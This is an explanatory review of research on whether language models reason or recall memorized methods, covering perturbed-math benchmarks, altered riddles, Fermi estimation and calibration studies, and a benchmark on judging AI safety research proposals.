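Even if no model's score had fallen, the results could not have shown that models find methods for themselves, because the standard versions of each question differ only in names and numbers. A program with 100 stored templates would answer all 5,000 GSM-Symbolic questions correctly, so the template-only baseline is 100%. The generator that wrote the questions also uses templates to compute its reference answers. The same limit applies when examiners change only the surface details of cyber challenges.

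A stored answer is wrong once the numbers change, so if a model's score holds steady, stored answers can't explain much of its success. If the score falls, the size of the fall gives a rough upper limit on how much they explain. Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87% on the original problems to 79.1% on the variants, so stored answers explain at most about 9% of its successes on the originals, provided the variants are no easier.

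Another difficulty with the original argument is that even success on the standard variants wouldn't have demonstrated reasoning by Mirzadeh and colleagues' own definition. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and contrast it with mimicking steps from training. Counting Valeria's bouncy balls isn't a novel goal for a model trained on thousands of similar subtraction problems.

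### Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) tests newer models on harder problems with changed numbers. It turns problems from the AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions, into templates. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The region is four diamonds with a total area of 8. The template replaces each 1 with a variable a, so the area becomes 8a², and setting a to 3 gives 72.

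Each problem had up to five generated variants. The loose score is the average accuracy over all variants, while the strict score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every variant.

| Model | Original AMC problems | Variants, loose score | Variants, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6% | 54.4% | 36.8% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
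| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |

Yao and colleagues emphasize the strict score, which requires a model to solve all five versions of a problem. On this score, six 7-billion-parameter models lost an average of 47.9% of their original AMC accuracy. But the original score has no such requirement. A model with an 80% chance of solving any version of a problem would solve five independent versions only 33% of the time, so its strict score would fall even if the new numbers made no difference. On the loose score, the same six models lost about 15%. That is still a real fall for some of them, and it fits the suspicion that they had seen the original problems.

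Scores hardly changed for stronger reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a large model from 2025, fell from 100% on the original AMC problems to 96.4% on the strict score. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the 2026 rerun of the school problems, treats the standard version as too easy to tell current models apart.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 18 models on altered versions of 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult competition for university students. Scores dropped slightly when only the variables were renamed, even when the new names were misleading, such as "surfacearea" for a volume. Other versions changed the setting and the numbers but kept the plan of the proof. On those, OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%, and the drop was no smaller for stronger models.

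Hao and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' main weakness is carrying a plan into a new setting. Scores may also fall because the altered problems are harder, since the same plan can lead to harder algebra. One original problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made with two cones, and the ratio of height to radius is two fifths of √5. With one cone, the plan is the same, but the last step is the cubic equation 15t³ − 32t² + 96t − 128 = 0, which has no such tidy solution. Competition problems tend to have neat answers because their writers choose the numbers carefully, and automatic rewriting can lose that neatness. To separate the two causes, researchers could give models the plan along with the altered problem. Hao and colleagues tried something similar by supplying the opening of an expert solution. This fixed many of the failures on renamed problems but few on problems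 with a new setting, which suggests that carrying out the plan was itself a large part of the difficulty.

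## Whether models notice that a familiar method no longer applies

A hard perturbation changes a problem so that a memorized method fails, which new names and numbers don't do. Examiners can often calculate in advance the wrong answer the method would give, then count how often models give it. A lower score could have many causes, but few of them would lead a model to exactly that answer.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem in which three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the solver has to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, and 10 of these are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

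In the altered problem, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter therefore has to sit between the other two, which is true for a third of the seating orders, so the answer is 1/36. A solver who counts consecutive trios as before will get 1/12.

Huang and colleagues gave the altered problem to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times. The model answered correctly half the time, and they attribute 30% of its mistakes to memory of the original problem. In one of these mistakes, the model correctly worked out that all three people must sit together, but then ignored the order and answered 1/12.

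Someone who had never seen the original could make the same mistake, so the predicted wrong answer doesn't prove that a model relied on memory. Suppose a model that uses the old method always answers 1/12, and a model that doesn't use it answers 1/12 through ordinary slips 5% of the time. If both were equally likely beforehand, an answer of 1/12 makes it about 95% likely that the model used the old method. If the rate of ordinary slips were 40% instead of 5%, that probability would drop to 71%. Examiners therefore need to know how often solvers who don't know the original give the same wrong answer.

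### Hard changes to competition mathematics

Huang and colleagues started with 279 problems from the highest difficulty level of MATH, a collection of American high school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each, changing as little of the text as they could. The simple version changes only surface details, while the hard version needs a different method. Both have new answers, so a model gets no credit for repeating the original one.

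| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard versions. The newest dates from December 2024, so these figures are out of date.

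After reading 20 mistakes, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are rough, since 8 cases out of 20 are compatible with a true share of about 20% to 64%. If the 40% figure is right, memorization explains about half of o1-mini's 16-point fall. The model failed 56 hard problems after solving an easier version, and 40% of those is about 22 problems, or 8 percentage points.

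Their category also includes errors other than blind use of an old method. One altered problem asks for the smallest integer n for which ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The original had 4 and 2 in place of 9 and 3, and asked for all values of n. o1-mini adapted the method and correctly found both solutions, 10 and 13, but sometimes answered the original question by giving both instead of the smaller one.

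An automatic count of wrong answers that match the original problem's correct answer gives lower figures. On hard problems, 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors (15%) matched. Across all 18 models, 6.5% of errors on hard problems matched, compared with 4.5% on the simple versions. But this count misses many cases of blind reuse, because when a change affects the numbers as well as the method, the old method gives a wrong answer that also differs from the original one. To catch those cases, examiners would have to apply the old method to every altered problem and record the result, as they would for a template-only baseline.

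Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered question. This raised most scores on the simple versions. On the hard versions, 24 of o1-mini's answers went from wrong to right and 24 went from right to wrong, so its score didn't change. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 answers became right and 27 became wrong, and the score rose from 38.7% to 49.5%.

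The researchers think the old solution misled the models on problems they got right without it and wrong with it. Some of those answers would probably have changed anyway, because models are inconsistent. Claude solved the round-table problem in only half of its attempts without seeing the old solution. In a further comparison, 14 of the 15 models scored higher on the hard versions when shown the original solution than when shown the solution to a random problem from the same subject, so the original solution evidently contained something useful even where its method no longer worked.

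### Whether the altered problems are simply harder

Much of the fall in scores on MATH-Perturb may be due to greater difficulty rather than memorization. The annotators wrote the hard versions to require more advanced skills, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making the numbers too large to try every case. *RIDE* (2025) reports that the scores of 23 models, including GPT-5, fell by an average of about 22% when competition problems were rewritten to be more difficult. o1-mini's score fell by about 17% between the original MATH problems and the hard versions. The problems and models were different, but the comparison suggests that greater difficulty alone could produce a fall of this size.

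*SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) also warns that a lower score doesn't show that a model reused its old approach. The study classified the problem-solving techniques that six models used on 115 of the MATH-Perturb problems, then measured how far the mix of techniques on the simple and hard versions differed from the mix on the originals. For Qwen3-8B, the distance was 0.043 for simple versions and 0.066 for hard ones, where 0 means an identical mix. All six models changed their approach more on the hard versions, and the difference already appeared in the opening steps. The models therefore weren't just repeating the old solution, though they may have changed to the wrong approach.

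A better way to rule out difficulty is to make the altered problem easier than the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) did this with 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Could they all end up the same colour?

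The chameleons could never all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference would be zero. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't bring any of them to zero.

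Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. Models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, often reusing steps from the harder solution. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also moved the easy version to a new setting, for instance by replacing the chameleons with football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model tested did better in the new setting, although the logic was the same. The models could therefore handle the logic, and their failures were due at least partly to the resemblance to a famous puzzle.

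### Whether the model assumes a typing error

A reader who sees a famous puzzle with one number changed may suspect a copying mistake and answer the usual version. For a chatbot, that can be the helpful response. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this explains models' wrong answers to altered problems. Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, which supplied the 158 altered problems that Wu and colleagues used, pairs simple school problems and brain teasers in Chinese with altered versions that need a completely different approach.

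In one pair of problems, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. They meet after 300 ÷ 130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

In a second run, the researchers added an instruction saying that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning.

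| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without it | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

In these results from April 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, then two of the leading reasoning models, lost 64 and 56 percentage points of accuracy. The instruction restored about a fifth of the loss for o1 and 6% for DeepSeek-R1. It should have restored most of the loss if the models had only been correcting what they took to be typos.

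The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair because the question didn't define fairness.

Models also seemed to answer as if every problem had a solution. On the 32 altered problems that have none, o1 scored 14% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3%. When Yan and colleagues gave o1 the instruction and an example of another unsolvable problem, its score rose to 41%. But this tendency explains only part of the overall fall. If only the altered problems with solutions were counted, o1 would still have scored only about 34% and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

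Showing models the original problem and its solution helped more than it hurt, as in MATH-Perturb. It raised o1's score on the altered problems from 29.9% to 38.2%, and to 49.4% when combined with the instruction. Perhaps the change is easier to notice when both versions are in the prompt.

### Changing the rules of arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from GSM8K solutions and applies one of nine new rules to them. For example, the plus sign might mean multiplication, or every result might go up by 5, so that 123 + 10 is 138. Models see up to 512 examples of the changes, which makes them hard to mistake for typing errors. The model either receives the rule in words or has to infer it from the examples.

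O'Brien and colleagues count an answer of 133 to this last question as a reversion error, because the model has used ordinary arithmetic. They count other wrong answers separately, as failed attempts at the new rule. Ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answer about 20% of the time by coincidence, since 2 + 2 and 2 × 2, for example, are both 4. The template-only baseline is therefore 20%, and nearly all the models scored close to that when they were given neither the rule nor examples.

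With 512 examples and no stated rule, GPT-5 scored 87.7% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 51.3%. GPT-5 closed about 85% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and Qwen2.5-72B closed about 39%. As the number of examples grew, Qwen2.5-72B made fewer reversion errors on most rules but more failed attempts at the new rule. It more often detected that the old rules had changed, even when it couldn't work out the new ones. On a few rules, such as reversing the digits of every number, it still often reverted to ordinary arithmetic after 512 examples.

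To separate the effect of familiar meanings from the difficulty of learning a rule, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the arithmetic symbols with letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. The model has to learn much the same rule, but the letters have no familiar meaning in arithmetic. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5-72B answered 99.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 44.5% when familiar symbols swapped meanings. This is probably the clearest evidence that a familiar meaning can itself cause errors, because the two tasks are otherwise so similar.

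The researchers also tested whether models ignored the strange examples as mistakes. For comparison, they made sets in which each example followed a different rule, so no single rule fit them all. On questions where the ordinary answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-14B still gave it 44.5% of the time after 64 of these inconsistent examples, but only 14.5% of the time after 64 consistent ones, so it evidently did not ignore the consistent examples as mistakes.

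Ambiguity was a problem when there were few examples. Many rules fit a single example, and when the researchers gave credit for any rule that fit, GPT-5's score rose by as much as 59 points. With 16 or more examples, the adjustment made almost no difference.

Some failures had little to do with inferring the rule. When the new rule was to write results in another number base, Qwen2.5-72B scored only 43.6% even when the prompt stated the base.

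### Riddles without the trick

O'Brien and colleagues have no human results to compare with these, partly because it would be hard to ask someone to read 512 sums. The comparison matters because people also tend to stick with familiar methods, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested models and people on 30 riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed.

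In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solver has to explain how, and the answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday. Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, and 100 people each answered three riddles and three altered versions.

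| Solver | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People did much better on the altered riddles than on the real ones, so the altered riddles aren't harder in general. The models looked for a trick in about half of their answers to the altered riddles, while people did so in 11.6% of theirs. Looking for a trick accounts for 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which by the researchers' estimate used a trick in about 98% of its answers to real riddles but only 3% of its answers to altered ones.

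People had the opposite habit, and usually got real riddles wrong by taking them literally. The same habit may explain some of their success on the altered riddles, since someone who took every question literally would do well on those without noticing the change. But people did change their approach, looking for a trick in 63.3% of their answers to real riddles.

Some of the altered riddles allow a clever answer as well as the obvious one, so Fascendini and colleagues scored the answers twice. The figures in the table count any logically valid answer on their list as correct. Counting only the intended answer gave the same overall pattern. Asking how something ordinary is possible hints at a trick, but the hint misled few people.

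Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, dealt with ambiguity by rewriting any puzzle for which a model found a valid but unintended answer. Models released between October 2024 and May 2025 still did worse than people on the 149 altered puzzles, despite near-perfect scores on the 25 originals. Such checks are worthwhile because ambiguity seems to explain much of the drop in scores when irrelevant clauses were added to problems in GSM-Symbolic.

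Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether memory was linked to errors by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recitation accuracy multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the real riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. If a model would otherwise solve an altered riddle half the time, that increase would lower its success rate to about 43%. The effect is modest, but it is hard to explain by difficulty or ambiguity alone, because recitation accuracy predicts opposite results on the two versions.

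### Whether newer models do better

All nine models in the riddle study answered with thinking modes switched off and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore show how the models do when answering quickly, but not necessarily how well they can do with time to check their answers.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) has a similar limit. It compared how likely each model was to answer "walk" or "drive" immediately, before writing out any reasoning. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The usual rule for short distances favours walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. Six of the seven models were more likely to answer "walk" in every phrasing of the question, and GPT-OSS-120B was more likely to answer "drive". For comparison, the study asked about trips to a coffee shop, where the usual rule is correct.

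In mathematics, the gap seems to have narrowed. On the 115 MATH-Perturb problems that *SHAPE of Thinking* used, o1-mini had scored 97.4% on the simple versions and 77.4% on the hard ones, a gap of 20 points. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, scored 94.0% and 84.0%, a gap of 10. Some of this improvement could come from item contamination, because the altered problems have been public since February 2025.

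Progress on riddles has varied by developer. The gap between scores on real and altered riddles shrank from 47 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but stayed at 43 from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, at 63 points. The study doesn't establish why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much better.

Greater ability doesn't reliably protect a model from the Einstellung effect in medicine either. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on medical cases altered so that the familiar diagnosis was wrong. It found no meaningful link between a model's size and its resistance to the effect. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best at ordinary diagnosis but also among the most susceptible, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a "bias trap rate" of 60.9%.

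None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. A useful experiment would be to run the 30 pairs of riddles on those models with thinking on and then off. If the gap disappeared with thinking on, the familiar trick would be only a first guess that the model can correct. If the gap remained, more thinking would not be enough for the model to notice that the trick no longer applied.

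## How to measure the judgement in an estimate

Good judgement in making an estimate includes noticing when a familiar method doesn't fit, choosing a sensible breakdown, estimating the inputs, knowing how far off the result could be and checking it for mistakes. A score for the final answer combines all of these, and errors in different parts can cancel out. T5's program for estimating the number of people in the air over Europe was meaningless but scored 0.98.

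### Scoring the parts separately

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on Science Olympiad questions such as "How many pennies would it take to cover the state of Pennsylvania?" Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres. If the pennies lie in neat rows, each takes up a square 1.9 centimetres wide, so the answer is about 3.3 × 10¹⁴.

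Suppose a model answers 2.5 × 10¹¹. An examiner who works in powers of ten can trace the error to its sources, because the separate errors then add up:

log₁₀(estimate ÷ answer) = b + d₁ + d₂ + … + a

Here b is the error that would remain if every input were correct, each d is the effect of a mistake in one input, and a is the effect of mistakes in arithmetic. The equation is exact if the breakdown uses only multiplication and division.

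| Part | What the model used | Better value | Effect, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | No gaps between coins | Coins in rows, with gaps | +0.1 |
| Area of Pennsylvania | 100,000 km² | 119,000 km² | −0.1 |
| Area of a penny | 4 cm² | 2.85 cm² | −0.1 |
| Arithmetic | 1,000 m² in a km² | 1,000,000 m² in a km² | −3.0 |
| Total | 2.5 × 10¹¹ pennies | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ pennies | −3.1 |

This answer gets a Fermi score of 0, the same as a wild guess, although the breakdown was good and the inputs were reasonable. The only serious mistake was in converting the units.

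To find b, the examiner puts accurate values into the model's own formula. This takes work because models use different inputs, and each input needs a reference value. Supplying the facts with the question is easier, but the choice of facts hints at how to break down the estimate.

Measuring uncertainty requires a separate question, such as a request for a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. To test how well the model checks estimates, an examiner could show it worked examples, some with a planted mistake, and count the mistakes it finds and its false alarms.

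Fortuna and Bertalanič took the arithmetic away from models by asking them to list the factors in an estimate and having a calculator multiply them. The average error of teams of three grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 3.5), so arithmetic was probably not the main problem. However, the ordinary prompt told models to state a number before their reasoning, so the experiment compared a quick guess with the product of several written factors. The guess did better, probably because errors in the factors can compound.

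### The same mistake in every sample

If a model's guesses scatter around the right answer, the average of many guesses should come close to it. In November 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 2.51 million answers from 15 open models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 529 problems from REALFP, most of them about 350 times per problem. The study expresses the error of answer k to question j, in orders of magnitude, as

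error = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

The model's average error over all questions is μ. Its average error on question j differs from μ by cⱼ, and uⱼₖ is the random remainder in its kth answer to that question. Suppose a model gives three answers to the penny question: 10¹¹, 10¹² and 10¹³. On a log scale they average 10¹², which is about 2.5 orders of magnitude too low. Averaging cancels the differences between the three answers but doesn't reduce this shared error.

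If A is the variance of c across questions and B is the average variance of u, the shared part accounts for

ρ = A ÷ (A + B)

of the variance. The median for the 15 models was 0.906. The formula for effective sample size applies here as it does to questions from one task family, so thirty answers from one model are worth 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1 independent answers.

Combining thirty answers from the same model reduced the average error by a median of only 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the right one, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no correlation between the errors of the combined answers after subtracting the average for each question and run. Each model's answers were independent samples from a distribution centred on the wrong number, so close agreement among them is poor evidence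 that they are right.

Letting the models discuss their answers didn't help much either. In teams of five, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers by 93% but left the error they shared almost unchanged. Models that revised their answers alone improved at least as much, though only by about 1%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, but no mixture beat a team made up only of the most accurate model.

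A large shared part doesn't mean that a model is bad at estimating. Llama 3.3 70B had a ρ of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for Marin 8B, but Llama was more accurate. Its mistakes were smaller and more consistent.

### The pull towards a million

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about 2 million. For Qwen2.5-72B, the fitted trend implies that a typical estimate would be about 230 times too low for a quantity of one trillion and about 50 times too high for a quantity of ten.

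People's estimates also drift towards the middle of a range, which can be sensible when they know little about the quantity. The models' estimates may likewise drift towards a million because the models lack information about the quantities, not because they tend to compress numbers they have learned.

One result supports this explanation. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line that converts a model's average estimates into the reference answers, both on a logarithmic scale, and tested it on other questions. The line drew the estimates closer together, whereas it should have spread them out if the models had been too cautious. It also barely changed the shared part of the error. The pull explained a median of only 17% of that part.

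### What could cause the shared errors

Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the pull towards a million. The models may have learned the same false or incomplete facts from similar text. Some questions may also be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers.

To check the answer key, the researchers looked for questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the reference. They found the 29 suspect answers by flagging questions where the middle half of the estimates lay within a factor of ten and the estimates differed from the reference by a factor of at least 30. The researchers could check four of these answers independently, and the models were right about all four. Most of the others belonged to badly defined questions.

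Removing all 29 questions reduced the average error the models shared by only 5.3%, so wrong reference answers are probably not the main cause of that error. But the check misses a wrong reference answer if the models' answers also differ from each other, and it flags a correct one if the models all make the same mistake.

The study also can't show which part of an estimate went wrong. A model that always chooses a bad breakdown and one that always uses the wrong population figure would both have large shared errors.

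The results also don't extend to frontier models. The 15 models ran with thinking modes off and a limit of 1,024 tokens, and were prompted to give the number first. A stronger model that works through a problem before answering might correct a bad first guess, or might follow the same bad breakdown every time. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test extended reasoning or looking up the facts that each question needs.

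### Estimates worth five samples

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) calculates its reference answers from real data. A program takes a dataset, such as a US health survey, chooses up to three conditions at random and computes an average for the records that meet them. One answer, for example, is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The program keeps a set of conditions only if the resulting average differs from the overall average by at least 5%. The benchmark has 178 questions about health, salaries and company funding, and few of the answers are likely to have appeared in print.

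A model answers with a probability distribution, such as a normal distribution with a mean of 90 kilograms and a standard deviation of 5. This distribution gives about a 68% chance that the true average is between 85 and 95. Renda and colleagues measure error as the distance between the distribution's mean and the true average. To compare questions with different units, they divide a model's average error by the average error of an estimate based on five randomly chosen records.

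They also score the whole distribution, which rewards calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a model is right. If F(x) is the probability that the model gives to values up to x, and y is the true value, the score is

∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true average is 90 kilograms and two models both put the mean at 80. The model with a standard deviation of 1 scores 9.4, while the one with a standard deviation of 10 scores 6.0 because it was less sure of the wrong answer.

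Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's estimate is as accurate as one from about five samples, but this number varied greatly between subjects. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from a given number of records.

| Records | Salaries | Company funding | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.0% | 50.8% | 74.3% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 50.8% | 59.5% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
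| 30 | 8.7% | 50.8% | 37.8% |

By this measure, o4-mini's estimates were worth between 10 and 20 records on health and fewer than five on salaries. For company funding, extra records made little difference, probably because a few very large deals dominate the average and small samples usually miss them.

The average of five records may be an easy baseline to beat. If people's weights have a standard deviation of 20 kilograms, that average has a standard error of about 9 kilograms. A model could do better on many health questions by giving the average weight of all adults and ignoring every condition. Comparing models with this template-only baseline would show how well their estimates account for the effects of diabetes or depression.

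Even so, the models' estimates were useful. Combining o4-mini's distribution with five records gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects. The models' stated uncertainty was less reliable. Their distributions were too narrow for health and company funding and too wide for salaries. Greater confidence was a good sign of greater accuracy only for health. Changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning made little difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

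### Ranges that are too narrow

Epstein and colleagues studied stated uncertainty on Fermi problems. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 test questions with reference answers rounded to a power of ten. They asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges at several confidence levels. The 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time and its 99% ranges 64%, so the requested confidence made almost no difference.

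A model could contain every answer by giving enormous ranges, so Epstein and colleagues also penalize width:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses the answer

For 99% ranges, α is 0.01. If the answer is 10¹⁵, a range from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ is two powers of ten wide and misses by one, so it scores 2 + 200 × 1 = 202. A range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁸ contains the answer, so it scores only its width, 8, which is much better.

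Their main remedy is conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to determine how much to widen the model's ranges. The examiner measures how far each answer falls outside the model's range, finds the distance that covers the desired share of answers, and extends every new range by that distance at both ends. With 500 known answers and a target of 99%, this is the fifth-largest distance. Widening the ranges brought the share of answers inside them close to 99% and reduced their average score from 293 to 119.

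The adjustment is the same for every question, so it doesn't help separate the questions a model can answer accurately from those it can't. It is also guaranteed to work only if the practice questions are effectively drawn from the same pool as the test questions. An adjustment learned from "How many X fit in Y?" might be far too small for questions about the economy.

Epstein and colleagues propose that the ranges are narrow because a model considers only some of the answers it has reason to think possible and ignores the extremes. This would explain why the share of answers inside the ranges levels off as the requested confidence rises, but they present it as an assumption.

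Wrong reference answers could also explain part of the shortfall. The reference for the penny question is 10¹³, about 33 times too low, so a model that gave a range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would count as overconfident even though its range contained the right answer. But errors like this would have to affect about a third of the questions to explain the whole shortfall, which seems unlikely.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models on various reasoning tasks, also found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest ones.

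### Judging research proposals

Estimates have right answers, at least in principle, and many can be made with a known formula. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a kind of judgement with no known template, namely which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their scores with a partner and revised them. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and had placed them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. The final test has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

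The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the correct answer 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, based on the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer.

Even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of skill. Guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time. These pairs aren't independent, since some proposals appear in as many as ten of them, and the best of 19 scores is likely to include some luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, which would make sense if it had some real ability.

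Newer models in the study did not do better. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, both released after Fable 5, were among those whose scores chance could explain.

The models also often fell back on judging how well a proposal answered the research question, although the instructions said not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated preferences by up to 25 points.

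### Whether expert opinion is a sound standard

Before filtering and discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and rose further when they required a two-point gap. TASTE therefore covers the comparisons on which experts are most likely to agree, and a high score would be weak evidence of good judgement on closer ones.

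Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct those mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views about the work's importance, novelty or practicality. Experiments could settle many of the expectations, but not how much weight novelty deserves.

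Imperfect labels also limit the score that even an excellent judge could get. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which makes q about 0.87. A model that always chose the better proposal would then score 87%, because 13% of the labels would be wrong. If researchers tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates their accuracy and the limit is lower still.

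The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals individually, or six minutes per proposal, and another hour for discussion. One reader who commented on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that the set-up gave them enough resources to form a considered opinion.

A larger panel would help with some of these problems. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes a majority vote among expert raters, whereas TASTE relies on one confident researcher for each pair. A vote should cancel individual mistakes, but mistakes that most of the experts share will remain, just as a model's consistent errors remain when thirty of its answers are averaged.

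Other tests compare models' answers with later events. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations, though its creators suspect this is a flawed measure of quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the research literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with the papers that four research communities published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods as those papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

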